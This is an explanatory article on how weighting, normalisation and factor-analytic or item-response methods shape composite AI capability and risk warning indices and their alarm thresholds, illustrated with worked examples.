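# Weighting schemes for composite AI capability and risk warning indices

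## What a composite warning index is and what a weight does

A composite index is a single number calculated from several separate measurements. The best-known example is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. A composite warning index also has a threshold, and reaching it triggers an alarm. For artificial intelligence, the measurements, called indicators, might include a model's score on a benchmark (a set of test questions) or the length of hacking task it can finish unaided, and the alarm might oblige a company or government to tighten its safeguards. Analysts multiply each indicator by a weight, which determines how much a change in that indicator moves the index. The choice of weights can therefore determine whether the alarm comes this quarter or a year from now.

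Capability indices track how much AI systems can do. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index. Risk indices try to track danger. For example, Concordia AI's monitoring platform follows models from 15 developers in cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Other indices score developers rather than AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assessed how eight leading firms manage immediate harms and catastrophic risks, and the institute has since published a Summer 2026 edition. Any of these can serve as a warning index once someone sets a threshold for it.

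### From signals to an alarm

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard manual on building such indices. It covers indices that rank countries and expressly excludes the composite leading indicators that economists use to try to anticipate turns in the business cycle, even though those are the most similar to a warning index. Its ten steps run from developing a theory of what is being measured to designing the charts. A warning index relies on five operations.

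The builder begins by choosing indicators, and the *Handbook*'s advice is to start from what one wants to measure and not from whatever data lie to hand. Then comes normalisation, since nobody can sensibly add percentage points on a quiz to hours of hacking. A common method is to subtract a baseline average and divide by a baseline spread:

zᵢ(t) = (xᵢ(t) − μᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ(t) is the raw reading of indicator i at time t, and μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that indicator over some reference period. A value of 2 means that the reading stands two standard deviations above where the indicator used to be. The builder next assigns each indicator a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, multiplies each normalised reading by its weight, and adds up the products:

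I(t) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ(t)

The last operation is a comparison with the threshold, c. The alarm date is the first t at which I(t) reaches c.

Because the alarm date is the first time the index crosses its threshold, one high reading can fix that date even if measurement error caused it, and a fall in the following quarter does not undo it. In a country ranking, by contrast, next year's edition can correct this year's.

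### A worked example

The table gives invented data for trying out any weighting scheme. It covers four indicators over eight quarters, each measured in standard deviations above baseline. Indicator A stands for general benchmarks, B for cyber tasks, C for biological assistance (how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon) and D for the automation of AI research. The threshold is 2.0.

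| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: general benchmarks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| B: cyber tasks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| C: biological assistance | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1 |
| D: automation of AI research | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1 |

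The last column gives the variance of each indicator's measurement error. A typical error is half a standard deviation (the square root of 0.25) for A and B and a full standard deviation for C and D, so a reading of 1.0 on C could easily come from a true value of zero. A rises by the same amount every quarter. B starts below A, matches it in the fourth quarter and then exceeds it. C barely changes for a year and a half and then jumps from 1.0 to 2.6. D falls in the second and fourth quarters but rises overall.

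Suppose the weights are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, chosen arbitrarily. The index for the fifth quarter is then 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.64. Reversing the order of the weights gives 1.16 from the same data. With a threshold of 2.0, this gap is large enough to shift the alarm date.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

In a weighted sum, the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ is how much indicator j must rise to offset a one-unit fall in indicator i. If A has a weight of 0.4 and D a weight of 0.1, D must rise by four standard deviations to offset a fall of one in A. This is narrower than importance, which is how people tend to read a weight. The OECD manual notes that index builders also think of weights as importance, even though the arithmetic uses them as trade-off rates. Kovacic's *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, lists both meanings.

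This tradeoff is awkward for a warning index because a low reading on one indicator can offset a high reading on another and prevent an alarm. Suppose three indicators sit at their baselines and only the fourth is rising. If the alarm threshold is c and the fourth indicator's weight is wᵢ, it sets off the alarm only when it reaches c/wᵢ. With a threshold of 2.0 and a weight of 0.2, that is ten standard deviations.

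Whether it is a defect to let a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another depends on what the indicators measure. If they are several noisy readings of one underlying quantity, a high value beside a low one probably reflects error in one or the other, and an analyst should want them to offset each other. If they stand for separate dangers, offsetting is hard to justify, because weak performance at automating AI research does not make help with a pathogen less dangerous. The manual makes the same point about countries. An analyst may decide that economic growth cannot compensate for lost social cohesion, and in that case the manual advises against weighted sums. A geometric mean makes offsetting harder when scores are low, and non-compensatory methods rule it out. The developers' safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set thresholds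 for specific capabilities instead of adding them up.

### Stated weight and effective weight

An indicator's stated weight is the share of the index that the builder assigns to it, such as a quarter. Its actual influence on the index also depends on how much it varies and how closely it moves with the other indicators, so that influence may be larger or smaller than the stated weight suggests.

Suppose an index combines a cyber score and a biology score, each with a stated weight of one half. Over the period of interest, the cyber score has a standard deviation of 3, the biology score has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the index is then ¼ × 9 + ¼ × 1, or 2.5. The cyber score contributes 2.25 of that, or 90 per cent, so the index mostly tracks the cyber score despite the equal weights. To give the two scores equal influence, the builder would have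 to weight the cyber score at one quarter and the biology score at three quarters.

The psychometricians Stanley and Wang gave this idea a formula around 1970. The effective weight of indicator i is the covariance between its weighted reading and the index, divided by the variance of the index:

εᵢ = cov(wᵢzᵢ, I) / var(I)

These shares add up to 1 over all the indicators, and in the example they are 0.9 and 0.1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that an effective weight can be negative, which makes it odd as a share, and that it captures only straight-line relationships. They prefer the main effect, which is the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one could hold the indicator fixed. If the relationship is a straight line, the main effect is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. Main effects do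 not add up to 1 when indicators are correlated, because holding one fixed also partly fixes the others.

Equalising the spreads does not cure the problem, and Paruolo and colleagues show why with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally. She puts all three on a scale with unit variance and gives each a weight of one third. Publications are uncorrelated with the rest, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. The main effect of publications is then 0.23, against 0.66 for each of the other two. A researcher on her staff could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publishing, under a formula that treats them identically. (With only two indicators of equal variance this cannot happen, since their correlation raises the influence of both by the same amount.)

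The same paper tests six published indices for such gaps. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had a stated weight of one third and school enrolment a weight of one ninth. Yet the two were almost equally influential, since holding income fixed would have cut the variance of the index by 84 per cent and holding enrolment fixed would have cut it by 81 per cent. In the Sustainable Society Index, which ranked 151 countries, two components each had a stated weight of two sevenths, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variance and the other for less than a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

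Paruolo and colleagues solved for the weights that would give each indicator its stated importance in five indices. For four of the five, some of the weights came out negative. In a warning index, a negative weight would mean that a rise in a danger signal lowers the index, which no one would accept. So a committee may agree on how much each indicator should matter and find that no usable set of weights achieves it.

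All six indices rank countries or universities, and one of the paper's conclusions does not carry over to alarms. The paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic" where indicators are strongly and about equally correlated with the index, since each indicator puts the countries in roughly the same order. Indicators of AI progress that rise together over time are in much the same position; in the worked example, A and B have a correlation above 0.99. But an alarm depends on the level of the index, so weights that hardly affect a ranking can still change when the alarm goes off. If one indicator is always twice another, any positive weights rank the quarters identically. With a weight of 0.9 on the larger indicator, though, the index reaches 2.0 when the smaller one is at about 1.05. With a weight of 0.1 on the larger indicator, the smaller one must reach about 1.8.

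Measuring every indicator in standard deviations above baseline does not equalise their influence either. Dividing by sᵢ gives each indicator unit variance in the reference period, but afterwards the indicators grow at different rates. If all four indicators in the table have a stated weight of 0.25, the effective weight over the eight quarters is 0.33 for B and 0.19 for D.

### How normalisation changes the weights

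Normalisation can change the effect of even carefully chosen weights. Substituting the normalisation formula into the index gives wᵢzᵢ(t) = (wᵢ/sᵢ) × (xᵢ(t) − μᵢ), so the weight on the raw reading is wᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the baseline standard deviation. Suppose two analysts give a benchmark the same stated weight, but one takes the baseline from a calm year with a standard deviation of 5 points and the other from a more volatile year with a standard deviation of 10. A one-point change in the benchmark then moves the first analyst's index twice as much as the second's.

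Changing the normalisation method has a similar effect. The most common alternative to standard deviations is min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range, so that every indicator runs from 0 to 1. The OECD manual warns that this can inflate indicators whose values lie close together, and that outliers can distort it. Over the eight quarters of the worked example, the ranges are 2.8 for A, 3.4 for B, 2.6 for C and 2.2 for D. Equal weights after min-max normalisation are therefore equivalent to weights of 0.24, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30 in the original units. A builder who made this switch only to tidy up the method would have moved a good part of the weight from cyber tasks to the automation of research, which is one of the two noisiest indicators.

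The ranges also change as new quarters are added. C stayed at or below 1.0 through the seventh quarter, and the same calculation at that point gives it a weight of 0.43. In the eighth quarter C jumped to 2.6 and its weight fell to 0.26, so the biological signal lost two fifths of its weight in the same quarter that it finally fired.

The problem gets worse if the builder recomputes the range every quarter from the data so far. In the third quarter all four indicators are at their highest values to date, so each scores 1 and the index is exactly 1. The same happens in the eighth quarter, although A has risen from 1.2 to 3.2 in between, so no threshold could separate the two dates. The eighth quarter's figures also lower the seventh quarter's index from 1.00 to 0.74, although nothing has been remeasured. Scaling by standard deviations has a milder form of this problem. Paruolo and colleagues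 note that standard deviations do not help comparison between successive editions of an index if the mean and variance change each time. A warning index needs a fixed baseline, or at least a rule for translating the threshold whenever the baseline changes.

The scale chosen for an indicator before normalisation also affects its influence on the index, though this choice does not appear in the list of weights. Suppose that the longest cyber task a model can complete goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight. In hours, the last step is four times as large as the first, but in logarithms all the steps are equal. An index built on hours, unlike one built on logarithms, therefore gives the indicator more and more influence as it grows. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody knows which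 scale is right, because no existing measure guarantees that equal steps on its scale are equal steps in ability. It notes that if ability were proportional to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it.

The essay accepts that a higher score usually means a more capable model, so the order of the readings is still meaningful. That may be enough for a ranking. But a weighted sum also depends on the size of the differences between readings, so a builder who chooses between hours and logarithms is implicitly choosing weights.

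## Equal weights

The simplest scheme gives each of the k indicators the same weight, 1/k, so the index is the plain average of the normalised readings. Some financial stress indices work this way, and the Artificial Analysis index weights its four categories equally. In the worked example each indicator gets 0.25, so the index is 0.25, 0.35, 0.80, 1.00, 1.40, 1.80, 2.20 and 2.90 over the eight quarters, and the alarm comes in the seventh.

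A committee may settle on equal weights because it cannot agree on any others. Psychologists in the 1970s also worked out a statistical argument for equal weights, which is that weights estimated from data often predict worse. This argument applies only when the builder knows whether a higher value of each indicator should raise or lower the index, the indicators are positively correlated, and there is too little data to estimate good weights.

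### Why equal weights lose so little

An indicator that points the wrong way weakens the warning, so the builder has to know that a higher reading on each indicator means more danger. This is usually easy to establish for benchmark scores but harder for incident reports, which may increase because systems are misbehaving more or because companies have become more candid. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, advises discarding any variable whose direction is in doubt.

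Positive correlation between indicators makes different sets of weights give similar results. If two indicators, X and Y, have equal variance and no correlation, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, even though they weight the indicators in opposite proportions. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the sums correlate at 0.93. Wainer traces the general result to a 1938 proof by Wilks that, with enough positively correlated variables, virtually any weights yield the same predictions.

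Wainer then calculated how much predictive accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of the best ones, which are usually estimated by regression on past data with a known outcome. He considered k uncorrelated variables that predict an outcome, all measured in standard deviations, where the best coefficient for each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If every coefficient is set to 0.5, each one that is off by γ lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by γ². Averaging γ² over the interval gives the expected loss per variable. Wainer put the total at less than k/96, but his proof leaves out the probability density, which is 2 on an interval half a unit wide. The correct figure is k/48, twice what he published. With three variables, the loss is still modest, at about 6 per cent of the outcome's variance, when the best weights would explain about 81 per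 cent.

This comparison assumes that the analyst could have known the best coefficients. In practice she estimates them from a sample, and the estimates fit the sample's noise and are skewed by its outliers. Equal weights use no data, so they avoid both problems. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), whose results Wainer reports, found that equal weights often predicted new cases better than regression did and almost never did drastically worse. They did not recommend equal weights when a sample is large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer disagreed, arguing that the loss is small even when the true weights are known.

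But his result depends heavily on the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes variables that barely matter. He tells the builder to drop those beforehand.

### Tests against regression and human judges

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence from real predictions. He called a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were set by something other than an optimising method, such as intuition, a random draw or a decision to make them all equal. In one case, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. An equal-weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity correlated with those ratings at 0.48. Regression weights estimated on half the students gave a correlation of 0.38 on new cases. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19, although that figure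 is based on only 23 of the students.

The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in five such comparisons.

| Outcome | Judges | Weights inferred from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
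| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat weights inferred from the judges' own past ratings, which strip out the judges' inconsistency but keep their priorities. Dawes attributes this to experts being good at picking the right variables but poor at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict survival, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

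The table has fewer independent comparisons with regression than it appears to, because both Illinois rows use the same 90 students. Equal weights beat regression in two of the three data sets. Regression did better in the third, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score. This fits Dawes's rule that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per variable before it beats equal weights on new cases. By that rule, an index with four indicators would need 60 to 80 observations, which would take 15 to 20 years to collect at one per quarter. Fitting weights also requires a record of the outcome being predicted, and no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics. Dawes recommended equal weights in a similar case, choosing students by their eventual professional fulfilment, which no one could measure at the time.

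One part of Dawes's evidence does not transfer to warning indices. Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that a correlation does not reflect how serious particular mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, so only the ranking matters. His main example was Denver's choice of a police bullet in the 1970s, when officials could not agree how to weigh stopping power against the harm the bullet might do to suspects and bystanders. Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights and found a bullet that was both more effective and less harmful than the old one.

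Ranking is not enough for an alarm, which also depends on when the index reaches a threshold. In the worked example, the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the same weights in reverse order produce indices that correlate at 0.99, but the first reaches the threshold in the sixth quarter and the second in the eighth.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists found the same result when combining forecasts. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to weight two forecasts so that the combination has the smallest possible error variance. The weights depend on how accurate each forecast is and how correlated their errors are. In practice, estimated "optimal" weights often do worse than a simple average. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues, for example, tried many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for growth or unemployment,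 although the evidence for improvement was stronger for inflation.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the error in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supplied the theory. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, when in fact they vary from sample to sample. If the analyst estimates the weight w from data independent of the two current forecasts, the error variance of the combination is

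var = V(w̄) + var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

Here V(w̄) is the variance the combination would have if its weight were fixed at the average value w̄, and y₁ and y₂ are the two forecasts. The second term is the variance added by estimating the weight, and it is never negative. For an equal weight, this term is zero because var(w) is zero.

A small example shows how the two terms compare. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 1.5. The best weight on the more accurate instrument is 0.6, which gives a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weights exactly reduces the variance by only 0.025. If an analyst instead estimates the weight from eight quarters of data, with every past reading checked against the truth, her estimate will have a standard deviation of about 0.18. This error adds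 0.18² × 2.5, or about 0.08, to the variance, for a total of 0.68, which is worse than equal weights. She would need about 24 quarters of data to match them.

The conclusion reverses when the instruments differ more. If the second variance is 4, equal weights give a combined variance of 1.25, while estimated weights give about 0.87 even with only eight quarters of data. The noisy and precise indicators in the worked example have the same four-to-one variance ratio, so the puzzle is a weak defence of equal weights there.

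Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined a forecast based on the latest value with one based on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated this a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the plain average had an error variance of 1.032, compared with 1.067 for the estimated optimal weights. When the forecasts differed most in accuracy, the estimated weights did better, with an error variance of 2.28 compared with 2.71 for the plain average. Wallis (2011) remarks in *Combining Forecasts* that competing forecasts often have similar variances, which would explain why plain averages so often do better.

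All of these results concern forecasts of a single quantity, so they say nothing about how to weight indicators of separate dangers.

### Five coding benchmarks and one biology test

Under equal weighting, a domain's influence depends on how many indicators the builder has for it, and AI has many more coding benchmarks than biological ones. Suppose an index averages one biology indicator and five coding benchmarks that measure almost the same thing. Coding then has five sixths of the weight. If all six indicators have the same variance and biology is uncorrelated with the rest, coding accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance of the index. With a threshold of 2.0, coding alone triggers a warning when the five benchmarks reach 2.4 standard deviations above their means, whereas biology alone would have to reach 12.

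Averages of forecasts have a version of this problem. Wallis describes forecasters who share some public information and also hold private information. A simple average counts the public information once for every forecaster, so the error in it never cancels. Suppose there are five forecasters, one public signal and five private ones, each with error variance 1. The average of the five forecasts has an error variance of 0.30, while an equally weighted average of all six signals would have 0.17. Adding forecasters does not help much, because the error variance of the average forecast cannot fall below 0.25.

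The usual fix is to average within categories first and then weight the categories equally. Coding and biology then each get a weight of one half, and either has to reach four standard deviations to trigger a warning alone. But the weights now depend on how the builder divides the categories. If she splits coding into software engineering and cyber offence, biology's weight drops to a third, and it has to reach six standard deviations. If she instead splits biology into planning, acquisition and production of a pathogen, its weight rises to three quarters. All of these divisions are defensible, and all of them give the categories equal weight.

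For example, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, scores generality on four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) and on sensorimotor ability. Half the weight goes to the average of the four reasoning abilities and half to sensorimotor ability, a split the paper supports with evidence that the body is central to human cognition. Each kind of reasoning therefore counts for an eighth of the score, a quarter as much as sensorimotor ability, instead of the fifth it would get if all five abilities were weighted equally.

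### When one indicator carries the danger

Suppose the danger depends on a single indicator that is uncorrelated with the others. If the others are also uncorrelated with one another, an equal-weighted index of k indicators has a correlation of 1/√k with the danger, which is 0.5 for four indicators. If the others are near copies of each other, the correlation is about 1/√(1 + (k − 1)²), which is 0.32 for four indicators and 0.20 for the six in the coding and biology index. That index would then explain 4 per cent of the variation in the danger.

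Wainer's theorem does not apply here, because the best coefficients are 1 and 0, which are outside his interval. Wainer would advise dropping the useless indicators, but the builder would need to know which danger is coming to do that, and an index covers several dangers because nobody knows which one to expect.

In the worked example, cyber tasks (B) and biological assistance (C) correlate at 0.81 over the eight quarters because both rise over time, as nearly every measure of AI capability does. A builder could take this as meeting the condition of positive correlation and miss that the two indicators' quarterly changes correlate at −0.40, so a jump in one does not indicate a jump in the other. If progress on A, B and D had stopped in the fourth quarter while C still jumped to 2.6 in the eighth, the equal-weighted index would have been 1.6, too low to trigger an alarm.

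### AI indices with equal domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an equally weighted index to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains, which include mathematics, working memory and visual processing, count for 10 per cent each. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

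They say they chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth and cover major areas of cognition". That is a good reason to include many domains, but it does not explain why speed should count as much as reasoning. Within the domains they use unequal weights, with induction counting for 4 per cent of the total, knowledge of history for 2 and planning for 1.

The weights hardly matter for defining AGI, because a model scores 100 per cent overall only if it scores 100 per cent in every domain, whatever positive weights the domains have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition this way, as requiring parity across the whole profile. The weights do matter if someone uses the score as a warning with a threshold below 100 per cent.

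Suppose the threshold is 60. GPT-5 scores 57, so the alarm does not sound. However, Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term storage and retrieval into two domains, while the psychologists' list of abilities, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), treats it as one. If we merge the two and weight the nine remaining domains equally, GPT-5 scores 61 and the alarm sounds.

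Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, rejects equal weights, arguing that they amount to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally and so are not neutral. He says a zero for memory storage should lower the score more than a zero for speed, because a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in humans, and gives an illustrative set that runs from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed. Memory storage gets 7 per cent, less than under equal weights. Applying his weights to the published domain scores therefore raises GPT-5 from 57 to 64, although he had complained that equal weights were too generous to systems without memory. He advises laboratories to report both the equal-weighted score and the reweighted one, and to treat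 a large gap between them as information about the model.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the weights equal and changes the averaging, so that strong domains compensate less for weak ones. He averages over a family of means that runs from the ordinary mean to the much stricter harmonic mean. GPT-5 falls from 58 (his figure for the ordinary mean) to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. These drops are far larger than any change that came from moving the weights, but they also depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the stricter means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean, one member of the family, is 16, and a floor of one thousandth would double it.

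## Weights from factor analysis and item response theory

With equal weights, the builder has to decide which indicators are distinct enough to count separately. Factor analysis instead calculates the weights from the correlations among the indicators. Psychologists developed it for mental tests. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability underlies them all. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a model closely related to Spearman's.

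### How correlations become weights

Principal component analysis is the simpler of the two usual methods. The analyst measures each indicator in standard deviations, so that every indicator has a variance of 1, and tabulates the correlation between each pair. She then looks for the weighted sum of the indicators that varies as much as possible. Larger weights would always give a larger variance, so she requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. If R is the table of correlations and v the list of weights, the solution satisfies

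Rv = λv

with λ as large as possible. The weighted sum is the first principal component, and λ, its eigenvalue, is its variance. Because k standardised indicators have a total variance of k, the component accounts for a share λ/k of the total. An indicator's loading is its correlation with the component, which equals √λ × vᵢ. To turn v into index weights, the analyst divides each entry by the sum of all of them.

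Suppose an index has three indicators, and coding and maths agree with each other much more than either agrees with biology.

| Correlation | Coding | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Maths | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Biology | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Coding and maths are interchangeable in R, so they get the same weight, a, and biology gets b. The condition Rv = λv then reduces to 1.8a + 0.2b = λa and 0.4a + b = λb. The larger solution is λ = 1.89, which gives b = 0.45a. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, coding and maths each get 0.41 and biology gets 0.18. The component accounts for 63 per cent of the variance.

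If biology's correlation with the other two rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, its weight rises to 0.29. At 0.8, all three weights are equal. An indicator gains weight when it correlates more strongly with the others, and neither its accuracy nor the danger it warns of enters the calculation.

Factor analysis goes further and assumes a reason for the agreement. In the one-factor model, each reading is the sum of a shared part and a remainder:

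zᵢ = ℓᵢg + uᵢ

Here g is the general factor, with variance 1, ℓᵢ is the loading of indicator i, and uᵢ is the part specific to that indicator. If the uᵢ are uncorrelated, the correlation between indicators i and j equals ℓᵢℓⱼ, so the analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. In the example, the squared loading is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.8 for coding and maths, and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.05 for biology. The factor therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in coding and maths but only 5 per cent in biology.

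The best estimate of g from the three readings weights each one in proportion to ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ²). The resulting weights are 0.49 each for coding and maths and 0.03 for biology. With a threshold of 2.0, biology alone would have to reach 78 standard deviations to set off an alarm, compared with 11 under the principal component weights.

This weighting is right for estimating g, but the remainder uᵢ combines measurement error with real ability that only indicator i measures, and the correlations cannot separate the two. A carefully designed biology test that measures something unrelated to coding therefore gets the same low weight as a poorly designed test that measures hardly anything.

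### One large component and some "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI, which covered 39 benchmarks at the time. The analysis includes only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and it uses each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Scores between 0 and 1 were first converted to logits, the logarithm of the odds. Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but most models have not been run on most benchmarks, so each missing score was filled with an average from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. Because the filled-in scores follow the pattern of the real ones by construction, this step may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

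The first component captured about half the variance. Its twelve largest benchmark weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of very difficult maths problems. All were positive, and Epoch interpreted the narrow spread as a sign of a single general capability.

Those twelve benchmarks account for 80 per cent of the squared weight. The rest is spread across all the others, including The Agent Company, OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test whether a model can do office work or operate a computer. Acting unaided on a computer is probably more relevant to a warning index than answering science questions, but it counts for less in this component.

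The same benchmarks have large weights in the second component. It gave positive weights of 0.33 to 0.42 to four benchmarks of acting in a simulated environment, and negative weights to two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. To judge whether the component was real, Epoch used parallel analysis, which compares each component with those that random data of the same shape would produce. The second component was borderline, and later ones looked like noise. The researcher interpreted the second component as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps maths, and a colleague said it described Claude. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

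Epoch offers two readings of the large first component. In the "deep" reading, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. It finds developers' spending on specialised training data more persuasive, though not conclusive.

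If the deep reading is right, a rise in the general factor is a warning about every capability, including dangerous ones that nobody tests. If the contingent reading is right, the correlations reflect how developers have divided their budgets so far, and a developer could break them by concentrating its spending on one dangerous domain, without raising the general factor much.

Epoch AI has also published the raw rank correlations between benchmarks with at least five models in common, which have a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found medians of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Its description of the method swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A maths benchmark thus correlates with a coding benchmark almost as strongly as with another maths benchmark. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many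 years of models tend to correlate more strongly, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

### The model behind the ECI

The ECI itself avoids filling gaps by using item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

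score(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly the expected score changes as capability passes that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4.

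| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is near its difficulty but gives little information about other models. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range of ability.

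Taking logits of both sides gives logit(score) = α_b C_m − α_b D_b. This is the one-factor model again, with capability as the general factor and the slope as the loading. The ECI differs mainly in that it allows for scores flattening out near 0 and 100 per cent and does not need every model to have a score on every benchmark.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original procedure, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The estimates depend on overlap between benchmarks. If models that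 took two benchmarks did worse on the second, that benchmark must be harder, and this lets Epoch compare a model that took only the first with one that took only the second.

However, benchmark scores do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, while the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

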